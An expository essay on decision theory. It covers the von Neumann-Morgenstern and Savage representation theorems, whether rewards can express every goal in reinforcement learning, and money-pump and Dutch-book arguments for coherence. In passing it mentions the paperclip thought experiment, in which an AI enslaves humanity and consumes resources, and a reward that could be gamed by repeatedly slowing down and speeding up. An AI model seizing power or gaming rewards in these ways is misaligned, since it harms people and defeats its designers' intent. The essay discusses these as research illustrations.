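Neither is obviously better, since $L$ has the smaller chance of Amsterdam and $M$ has the larger chance of Cardiff. But the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so independence lets us replace Bangkok with that gamble. Lottery $L$ then has only two prizes, and the chance of Cardiff is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65.

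This reduced version of $L$ and lottery $M$ both contain a 0.6 chance of Cardiff and a 0.35 chance of Amsterdam. They differ only in the remaining 0.05, which goes to Cardiff in the reduced $L$ and to Amsterdam in $M$. The reduced $L$ is therefore better than $M$ by independence, and the original $L$ is better than $M$ by transitivity.

The expected utility of $L$ is also 0.65. For any lottery, the chance of the best outcome after all the substitutions equals the lottery's expected utility, $\sum_o p(o)\,u(o)$. An agent who obeys the axioms prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so the agent must rank lotteries by expected utility.

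The axioms are therefore quite demanding. Once we know how the agent ranks the three cities, the single answer "3/4" determines its preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over them. An agent who gives that answer but prefers $M$ to $L$ violates an axiom.

### What the numbers don't mean

Any function that represents these preferences must place Bangkok's value three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The values for Amsterdam and Cardiff can be any numbers, provided Cardiff's is higher. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4, and the new function is $4u + 1$. Like the courier's switch from minutes to seconds, a change of this form affects no choices. By the theorem, no other kind of change gives a function that represents the same preferences.

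This uniqueness result limits what anyone can infer from a utility function. Cardiff's utility is a third higher than Bangkok's on the original scale and a quarter higher on the new one, so it makes no sense to call Cardiff a third better. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales, so that comparison is meaningful. However, the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* stresses that these utilities are cardinal, meaning that the sizes of their differences matter, only in the context of lotteries. Someone might answer "3/4" because they like Bangkok a great deal or because they dislike gambling with holidays.

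You also can't tell from the numbers whether any of the outcomes is good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one person might be delighted with Cardiff while another, with exactly the same preferences, finds it the least bad option. So if one of them can go to Cardiff and the other has to go to Bangkok, their utility functions don't determine which arrangement does more good in total. To add the two functions together, you would need a further assumption about how their scales compare.

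### What is left without each axiom

Without completeness, there may be no single utility function that represents the agent's preferences. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes the usual alternative, which is to use a set of utility functions. The agent then prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks the first higher.

Without transitivity, there may not even be a function that gets the order right. If an agent prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff, Amsterdam's number would have to be higher than itself. We could still assign a number to each *pair* of options, positive if the agent prefers the first and negative if it prefers the second.

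Without independence, an agent may still have a score for every lottery, but the score need not be an average over outcomes. For example, an agent could take the average and subtract a penalty for the spread of the results. An earlier edition of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some version of independence is necessary for the value of a lottery to be a probability-weighted sum. Many people violate independence in Allais's well-known choice problems, which therefore challenge the assumption that agents score lotteries by averaging.

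Without continuity, the agent may need several utility functions in a strict order of priority. For example, someone who would accept no extra risk of death for any amount of money compares lotteries first by the chance of survival, and uses expected income only to break ties. No single real-valued utility function can represent these preferences, because with any finite weight on survival, a small enough risk of death would be worth taking for the money.

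### Savage's theorem: probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that an agent knows the probability of every prize, but most agents don't. In 1954, Leonard Savage gave conditions under which an agent's preferences determine both a utility function and a probability function.

Savage replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, uses Savage's example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and to throwing the omelette away if the egg is rotten. Savage's method separates the cook's beliefs about the egg from the cook's preferences about the omelette.

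We can infer which of two events an agent thinks is more likely from which one it would rather bet on. If the courier would rather win a prize when the crossing is open than win the same prize when it is shut, the courier presumably thinks the crossing is more likely to be open. Savage defined finding one event more likely than another as having this kind of preference.

We can get from comparisons to numbers by comparing the crossing with coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the courier regards all of these as equally likely, would rather bet on an open crossing than on any 819 of them, and would rather bet on any 820 of them than on an open crossing. Then the courier's probability for an open crossing lies between 819/1,024 and 820/1,024 (roughly 0.7998 and 0.8008). More tosses would narrow the range.

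Six axioms make this work in general:

- Preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, replacing that shared outcome with another doesn't change which act is better. This is the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence.
- The ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state in which they occur.
- The agent's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
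- The agent isn't indifferent between all acts.
- If one act is better than another, we can divide the states into events so small that changing the outcome of either act in any one of them doesn't reverse the preference.

Once these axioms have produced a probability for each event, every act is in effect a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities. The agent then ranks each act $f$ by

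$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of the act in state $s$. There is only one probability function $P$ that fits, and $u$ is again unique apart from its zero point and unit.

However, Savage's theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so one outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" so that the ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state. But then there must also be an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. More detailed descriptions of outcomes make this state-independence axiom more plausible, but they also require more absurd acts.

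The sure-thing principle also makes sense only if acts don't affect the probabilities of the states. Suppose a smoker treats "I live long" and "I die young" as the states. Smoking may be more pleasant than abstaining in both, but that doesn't justify smoking, because it makes an early death more likely. Savage would have to replace these states with something smoking can't change, such as the smoker's physical susceptibility to its effects. But to choose suitable states, we already need to know what the agent believes about the effects of smoking, and the theorem was supposed to derive the agent's beliefs.

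### What Jeffrey and Bolker change

Richard Jeffrey avoided these difficulties in 1965 by applying both probability and desirability to propositions. "It rains" is a proposition, and so is "I take route B". An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true:

$$Des(p) = \sum_i P(p_i \mid p)\,Des(p_i)$$

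Here the $p_i$ are mutually exclusive propositions that together cover every way for $p$ to be true. The probabilities are conditional on $p$, so the smoker can use length of life directly and assign a lower probability to a long life given smoking. When the weather is cold, the agent needs no preferences about lemonade in hot weather, because the theory leaves out propositions that the agent regards as impossible.

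The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and every proposition must be divisible into finer ones. Preferences must also satisfy two further axioms, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that if $p$ and $q$ can't both be true, "$p$ or $q$" is never better than both or worse than both. Impartiality is in effect a test for equal probability. Suppose the agent is indifferent between incompatible propositions $p$ and $q$, and a third proposition $r$, incompatible with both, is better. If $p$ is less probable than $q$, "$p$ or $r$" is better than "$q$ or $r$" because it gives a higher chance of $r$. Indifference between the two combinations therefore suggests that $p$ and $q$ are equally probable, in which case the agent should stay indifferent when any other suitable proposition replaces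 $r$. Jeffrey's defence of this axiom was that it "is there because we need it."

Bolker's theorem gives up most of Savage's uniqueness. Suppose an open crossing has probability 0.5 and desirability 1, a shut crossing has probability 0.5 and desirability −1, and no proposition has a desirability outside this range. Now define new functions for every proposition $X$:

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}Des(X)\big), \qquad Des'(X) = \frac{Des(X)}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}Des(X)}$$

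The new functions satisfy Jeffrey's equation and rank all propositions in the same order as before. But an open crossing now has probability 0.75 and desirability 2/3, and a shut one has probability 0.25 and desirability −2. So the agent's preferences don't determine whether it thinks the crossing is more likely to be open than shut or equally likely to be either.

Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that on an infinite domain like Bolker's, two probability functions that put all propositions in the same order must be identical. So if two different probability functions fit an agent's preferences, they must order some propositions differently. This ambiguity is a serious problem for economists who think that only preferences can reveal beliefs. James Joyce thinks reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs, and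 he gets a unique probability function by adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable.

### Does utility explain preference or only summarise it?

Philosophers disagree about what these theorems show. Buchak separates two questions that realists and constructivists tend to conflate. The first is whether preferences *define* an agent's utility function or are merely evidence of it. The second is whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real. A functionalist, for example, can hold that utility is a real mental state defined partly by its role in producing preferences.

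Whether a utility function can explain preferences depends on what utility is. If utility only summarises preferences, explaining a courier's preference for route B by its higher expected utility is circular, because we assign route B the higher number on the basis of that preference. If utility measures a real attitude, such as strength of desire, the explanation is a causal claim, and it could be false even if the courier obeys every axiom.

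The theorems alone can't show that utility is real in this sense, because an agent they represent as a maximiser may not be one. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, compare representing such an agent as a maximiser to representing a cash machine as a tireless human teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximiser, acquires the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. The theorem still assigns him the same functions as before, although they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

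The rule for combining beliefs and desires is uncertain too. *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives several ways to transform an agent's probabilities while keeping the preferences the same. One is to replace each probability $p$ with $10^p$. The courier's probability of 0.8 that the crossing is open becomes about 6.31, and the 0.2 that it is shut becomes about 1.58. If the courier takes the logarithm of each number before multiplying it by a utility, the courier will make the same choices as an ordinary maximiser. This rule is needlessly complicated, which may be a reason to reject it, but the axioms don't exclude it.

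One could add the assumption that the functions in the theorem describe people's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that, as a claim about psychology, this conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to save \$10 on a \$50 grocery bill, but not on a \$2,295 computer. We could keep the assumption by counting every impulse and bias as part of a person's utility. But utility would then be whatever in their preferences their beliefs don't explain, and it would be trivial that people maximise it.

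That seems right about what the theorems can establish on their own, but it doesn't show that utility is unreal. Meacham and Weisberg themselves think degrees of belief and utility could be legitimate theoretical notions, though psychologists would have to justify them by ordinary empirical work.

Wedgwood makes a more radical objection to what he calls the neo-Humean view, which holds that rational choices maximise expected utility, and that utility measures what the agent happens to prefer rather than what is good. He argues that no utility function can measure such preferences, even in a perfectly rational agent. One reason is that the theorems require preferences over infinitely many options, which no finite mind has. A common reply is that rationality requires only that an agent's actual preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent set. Wedgwood's main argument is that rational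 preferences don't have to be coherent in the required way, and he considers three things a preference could be.

If preferences are likings, they can conflict without being irrational. A person can like someone's company because they are witty and also dislike it because they are callous. Likings of this kind don't add up to one ranking.

We could instead define preferences as choices. Suppose an agent can't rank a career in the army against one in the church, and so treats both as acceptable. If we add a second army career that pays \$500 more, the agent will accept the church or the better-paid army career but not the original one. The agent now chooses the church over the original army career, though it had no preference between them before. A utility function can't represent this change, because it gives each option the same number whatever the alternatives are. Treating "the army when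 a better-paid army career is available" as a different outcome doesn't help, because the theorem requires the same outcomes to appear in many different lotteries.

The remaining possibility is that preferring one option to another means judging it to be better. Suppose an agent is 51% confident that $A$ is better than $B$ by 1 unit of value, and 49% confident that $B$ is better by 100. The agent thinks $A$ is probably better but should clearly choose $B$. We could fix this by defining preference in terms of *expected* goodness, and such preferences would satisfy the coherence axioms. But then the agent's beliefs about goodness would already determine its preferences, and utility would be redundant. Wedgwood concludes that rational agents maximise expected goodness instead.

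The argument about careers is probably the weakest of these. A defender of utility could define preference by what the agent would choose when offered only two options. The church and the original army career would then remain unranked whatever else was available. The preferences would be incomplete, so representing them would take a set of utility functions instead of one, but they wouldn't be incoherent. Wedgwood's objection also doesn't apply to economists' use of utility. He accepts that a utility function may be useful for predicting behaviour, but thinks a theory of rationality has to be about an agent's real mental states.

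## Which goals can be written as a sum of rewards over time?

The representation theorems give a number to each complete outcome. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, agents usually receive a number at every step and try to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

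Saying that a goal can be written as a sum of rewards over time is a stronger claim than saying that the agent has a utility function. Suppose a courier has to deliver a left shoe and a right shoe to the same customer, and one shoe is worthless without the other. A utility function can give 1 to a day on which both arrive and 0 to any other day. But if each delivery earns a fixed reward, each shoe must earn 0 because delivering it alone is worth 0, so delivering both also earns 0 instead of 1.

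### Rewards that depend on the whole history

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identify the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action that follows it. To compare policies that run forever, they count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the agent always finds the histories produced so far by the first at least as good as those produced by the second.

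If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ over histories, and we can turn it into rewards immediately:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the transition $t$, so the reward for a step is how much it raises the utility of the history so far. When we add up the rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history (taking the empty history's utility as 0). In the shoe example, the first shoe to arrive earns 0 and the second earns 1, regardless of which shoe comes first.

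The four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened, but an agent might need unlimited memory to compute such a reward. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition. This lets the Bellman equation reduce a long plan to one-step choices. The goal in the shoe example satisfies the four axioms, but no Markov reward can express it.

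### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $A$ and $B$ be any two lotteries over histories, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery in which $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. Each transition $t$ must have a discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

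This is a way of stating, using only preferences, that putting $t$ first multiplies the difference in value between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$.

The axiom is easiest to understand when $\gamma(t) = 1$. Suppose $A$ is an excellent day's work, $B$ is a dull one and $t$ is an hour in traffic. Each lottery has two equally likely outcomes. In the first, the agent gets either the excellent day after traffic or the dull day without traffic. In the second, the agent gets either the dull day after traffic or the excellent day without traffic. Both lotteries give the same chances of each kind of day and of traffic, and the axiom requires the agent not to care which day the traffic delays.

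We can get the formula for rewards by letting $B$ be the empty history, which has a utility of 0. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by $1 + \gamma(t)$ gives $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$. If we call $u(t)$ the reward $r(t)$, then for any history $h$,

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward and discount function fit them in this way. The preferences in the shoe example fail this test because each shoe alone has utility 0, so the formula gives the pair a utility of 0 whatever the discount factor.

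A sum of rewards can express more goals if the discount factor is allowed to vary between transitions. If the courier only has to make at least one delivery, any delivery can earn 1 and have a discount factor of 0, so that nothing afterwards counts. All other transitions earn 0 and have a discount factor of 1. The format still can't express goals in which a past event changes which future is better. Bowling and colleagues show that if discount factors may exceed 1, their axiom is essentially equivalent to an earlier axiom called memorylessness, under which putting the same event before two futures never reverses the preference between them.

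For a given preference over histories, the reward is unique apart from its scale. A designer who only cares which policy is best can choose from more reward functions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* gives the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets intermediate goals. Rewarding each improvement in the runner's times is safe only if getting slower carries a matching penalty. Otherwise the runner could collect rewards forever by slowing down and speeding up again.

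### A task with no Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues define tasks by behaviour instead of by preferences over histories. A designer divides the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a reward function captures the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected total reward than every unacceptable one. They show that for some of these tasks, no Markov reward function does this.

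Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. An equivalent example is a courier who makes one delivery every morning and another every afternoon, taking either route A or route B each time. The dispatcher wants both routes checked every day, so the courier must use different routes in the morning and the afternoon. Let $f$ be the reward for the morning's choice and $g$ the reward for the afternoon's, including any discount.

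| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | $f(A) + g(B)$ |
| B | A | Yes | $f(B) + g(A)$ |
| A | A | No | $f(A) + g(A)$ |
| B | B | No | $f(B) + g(B)$ |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to $f(A) + f(B) + g(A) + g(B)$, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of $f$ and $g$ works.

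This violates the fifth axiom because the better afternoon route depends on the morning route. Multiplying the difference between two futures by a discount factor can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it.

The dispatcher could still get acceptable behaviour by rewarding A in the morning and B in the afternoon. This rewards only one of the two acceptable plans, which does no harm until circumstances change. Suppose route B closes every afternoon. Taking A twice now earns one reward and taking B then A earns none, so the courier will take A twice, even though B then A is acceptable and still possible. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

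Ruling out only one of the four policies is easier. If the dispatcher forbids using B twice, a reward of 1 for each use of A gives the other three policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the forbidden one 0. But no reward can give the three acceptable policies equal totals and the fourth a lower one. If the three totals were equal, switching routes in the morning or the afternoon would never change the total, so using B twice would score the same as the rest.

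Rewards also can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Abel and colleagues describe another task in which the designer accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward can make one policy better than the other, but that seems to be a fault in the task rather than in rewards. On Bowling and colleagues' account, the two policies are equally good because they produce the same histories.

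Some environments have no inexpressible task, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* restates the theorem as if every environment had one. If there is only one state, for example, the designer can reward the acceptable actions. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't limited to a few unusual examples, but a random set of policies is a poor model of what people want done, so it's hard to tell how often a designer would meet the problem in practice.

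### Adding memory to the state

Recording the morning's route in the state solves the dispatcher's problem. "Afternoon, having taken A" and "afternoon, having taken B" are then different states, and the reward can be 1 for an afternoon route that differs from the morning's. Both acceptable policies earn 1 and the other two earn 0. This reward is Markov because the state now includes the relevant part of the past.

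A larger problem is that memory multiplies the number of states. Remembering one choice between two routes doubles the number of afternoon states, and remembering 20 such choices could multiply it by more than a million. An agent that learns by trial and error may then have to learn what to do in each state. Most tasks need much less memory, but somebody has to work out which parts of the past matter.

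A reward machine is one way to store only what matters. It moves between a few internal states as the agent makes progress. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. In the paper's mining example, an agent that reaches the marketplace earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Ordinary reward machines can only output fixed numbers, so the paper extends them to cover noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out another limitation of ordinary reward machines. In a simulated office where an agent must complete subtasks in a fixed order for rewards of 1, 2 and 10, they work only if the environment reports when each relevant event has happened. The designer therefore has to supply labels for these events as well as the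 rewards.

For some goals, an agent needs to remember only a running total of its rewards. An agent whose goal is to finish with exactly 5 points should seek more when it has 3 and avoid more when it has 5, so its best action depends on its score so far. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add this total, which they call stock, to the state and adjust it for discounting. They trained a single agent that could reach various specified scores in the video game Pong. Their method also covers goals such as keeping several quantities near a target, as an animal does when it regulates its body.

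### Goals that memory doesn't repair

Memory solves the problem only when the agent's preferences satisfy the first four axioms. An agent that accepts no extra risk of some disaster for any reward, like the person who put survival before money, violates continuity. No single number per step can represent such an agent's goal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that two numbers per step can represent it, one for safety and one for everything else, if the agent's preferences are also memoryless.

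Dropping continuity changes surprisingly little else. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, some fixed rule without randomness is still optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. If the environment is known, a designer may not even need the pair of numbers. Suppose any two policies with different risks of disaster differ in that risk by at least 0.1, and their expected rewards never differ by more than 50. With a penalty of more than 500 for the disaster, the agent will then always prefer the safer policy. But if the agent moves somewhere with a risk it could reduce by only 0.001, a penalty of 501 means that it will forgo the reduction for any gain in expected reward above about 0.5.

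Constraints on averages are a different problem, because they violate independence. Suppose a fast van delivers 10 parcels with 3 litres of fuel, a slow van delivers 6 with 1 litre, and the dispatcher wants as many deliveries as possible with an expected fuel use of at most 2 litres. The best plan is to choose the van by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average of 8 parcels delivered and 2 litres used. An agent that maximises an expected total can never strictly prefer the coin toss to both vans, because the coin toss's expected total is the average of the two vans' totals and can't be higher than both.

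Goals that penalise uncertainty can require memory and also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Suppose it scores a policy by the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first number guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and recommend adding memory. With memory, a reward can produce the right policy here, but it can't reproduce the agent's whole ranking. The agent prefers a guaranteed 2 to a guaranteed 0, so independence requires it to prefer an even chance of 2 or 0 to a guaranteed 0. It instead prefers the guaranteed 0, because the even chance scores 1 − 3 = −2.

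Common methods in reinforcement learning depart from the axioms too. Many give the agent a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions, and the value of a state $s$ becomes

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a higher $\beta$ makes the agent favour the better actions more strongly. If $\beta = 1$ and two routes are each worth 10, being able to choose between them is worth about 10.69. By independence, a random choice between them should be worth exactly 10.

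Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reconciles the bonus with expected utility by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. The extra 0.69 is then the value of being able to choose. Pitis derives the formula from assumptions about choice, including that the relative probability of choosing two actions depends only on the difference in their values. Another assumption, which Pitis acknowledges is strong, links the probability of choosing an action to the value the agent would lose without it. This assumption also has odd results when actions are near-duplicates. For example, adding a third route that differs from the second only in name raises the value to about 11.10.

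### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, Sutton's earlier claim that rewards can express every goal. Sutton co-wrote the paper, which explicitly separates the two claims.

Silver and colleagues argue that maximising even a simple reward requires many abilities in a complex world. An agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a company. Their main real example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game. It learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate objective for each. Silver and colleagues admit that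 such games are far narrower than the natural world, and they give no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn elsewhere.

The courier with two routes does not count against this claim, because the claim requires only that maximising some rewards takes intelligence. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. Goals that cannot be written as a sum of rewards matter more when a designer wants the agent to do something in particular.

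Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents have several objectives, and that combining them into one number loses something. One of their reasons is that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose an animal can get 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 units of each. If it needs both to survive, the third plan is best. But with weights that add up to 1, the third plan always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

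This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the state records how much food and water the animal has obtained, the animal can earn a reward whenever the smaller of the two totals rises. The third plan then earns 4 and the others earn nothing. Vamplew and colleagues' other example, a strict order of priority, is a real exception, for the reason Shakerinava and colleagues give.

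Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. An agent that has learned about each objective can adapt quickly when their relative importance changes, and people can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Vamplew and colleagues find the pebble collector alarming and compare it to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Separate objectives would probably make such a mistake easier to diagnose, but they wouldn't prevent it on their own, because the agent still needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them, and a designer can get that rule wrong.

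Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the field for taking the reward hypothesis for granted. They rely on Bowling and colleagues' theorem, and their main concern is completeness. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, and it isn't obvious how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, but a designer who writes a reward function has to compare such things anyway. They recommend knowing what rewards exclude and being open to other ways of describing goals, but not abandoning rewards.

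*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), a biological response, accepts the theorem but questions how well the hypothesis fits living things. It distinguishes an organism's ultimate goal, surviving long enough to replicate, from the goals that serve it, such as regulating temperature or acidity, and argues that the hypothesis has separate problems at each level. According to the theorem, if a bacterium's goal is a preference over histories and no Markov reward can express it, the goal must violate at least one of the five axioms, and a critic should be able to identify which.

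## Does an agent lose out if it is not an expected-utility maximiser?

The representation theorems describe agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, but they don't give an agent any reason to satisfy them. The best-known reason is that violating the axioms can be costly. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument with roughly these steps:

1. An agent that doesn't choose as if maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations. Such a strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
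2. Sufficiently capable agents don't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents choose as if maximising expected utility.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put forward a version of this in 2007, claiming to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) develops the idea and refers to "a large family of coherence theorems" that connect expected utility with avoiding self-defeating behaviour.

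Philosophers mostly use arguments of this kind to show that rational agents *ought* to satisfy the axioms, while AI researchers use them to predict that advanced AI systems *will*. The prediction needs more support, because the mere possibility of a loss might show that a preference is irrational, but it is weak evidence of which preferences agents will have if the loss never happens.

### Paying to go round in a circle

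Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Suppose the traveller starts in San Francisco and will pay $1 for a ride to any city they prefer to the one they are in. A taxi driver can take them to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco, leaving them where they started but $3 poorer. This is a money pump, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

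A traveller who knows all this in advance can avoid the trap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, analyses such cases by backward induction, working out the last choice first. Suppose the driver leaves as soon as the traveller refuses a ride. In San Jose, the traveller would pay to go to San Francisco. So if they accept the ride from Berkeley to San Jose, they will end up in San Francisco, $3 poorer, and if they refuse it, they will stay in Berkeley, $1 poorer. They prefer Berkeley, so they take only the first ride.

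Gustafsson gets round this by changing the offers. The driver starts by asking for $1 to go away. If the traveller refuses, the driver offers a free ride to San Jose, and if they refuse that, a free ride to Berkeley. The traveller would accept the ride to Berkeley, so refusing San Jose means ending up in Berkeley. They prefer San Jose to Berkeley, so they would accept the ride to San Jose. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up in San Jose, and the traveller would rather be in San Francisco with $1 less. So they pay, even though they could have stayed in San Francisco for free by refusing all three offers.

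In this version, the traveller pays because they look ahead. The argument assumes little about their future rationality, because every offer they would accept ends the game. It does, however, assume that a choice should depend only on the options still ahead, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Without this assumption, the traveller could decide to refuse every offer and stick to that decision.

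The pump rules out cycles of strict preference, but transitivity also applies to indifference. Suppose someone can't taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes. They are indifferent between coffee with one lump and with two, and between two and three, but they prefer three to one. Gustafsson turns this into a cycle of strict preferences by adding small charges. For example, they prefer three lumps for 2 cents to one for free, one for free to two for 1 cent, and two for 1 cent to three for 2 cents. This assumes that any charge, however small, turns indifference into a strict preference.

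### Betting against yourself

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent has 0.6 confidence that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 confidence that it won't. The agent will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever the weather.

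If both confidences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for $0.80 and collect $1. The agent can avoid a guaranteed loss only if its confidences add up to 1.

Similar arguments support other rules of probability. Yudkowsky gives an example that works for the following three tickets, each with a prize of $1:

- A ticket that pays if it rains, which the agent prices at $0.60.
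- A ticket that pays if the crossing shuts, with a refund if it doesn't rain, which the agent prices at $0.70.
- A ticket that pays if it rains and the crossing shuts, which the agent prices at $0.20.

The bookmaker sells the agent the rain ticket and the refundable ticket, and buys the joint ticket from the agent. If it stays dry, the bookmaker gains $0.40. If it rains, the bookmaker gains $0.10 whether or not the crossing shuts. To avoid this sure loss, the agent must price the joint ticket at 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42, as the rule for conditional probability requires.

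These arguments assume that, for any ticket, the agent will buy or sell at the same price. Yudkowsky admits that this would be unwise in real life, and treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers having more to having less. Dutch books constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, so its probabilities can obey the probability axioms while its preferences violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

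### Paying to prevent your own choice

To show how an agent can lose out by violating independence, Yudkowsky adapts one of Allais's choice problems. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But we can produce the second pair of gambles from the first by tossing a coin and paying nothing if it lands heads. By independence, adding the coin toss shouldn't reverse anyone's preference.

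Suppose a switch determines whether the agent gets the guaranteed million or the gamble for $5 million if a coin lands tails, and it is set to the guaranteed million. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the agent now prefers the guaranteed million and pays another penny to move the switch back. If it lands heads, the switch has no effect and the agent has still paid a penny. In either case, the agent would have done better to leave the switch alone.

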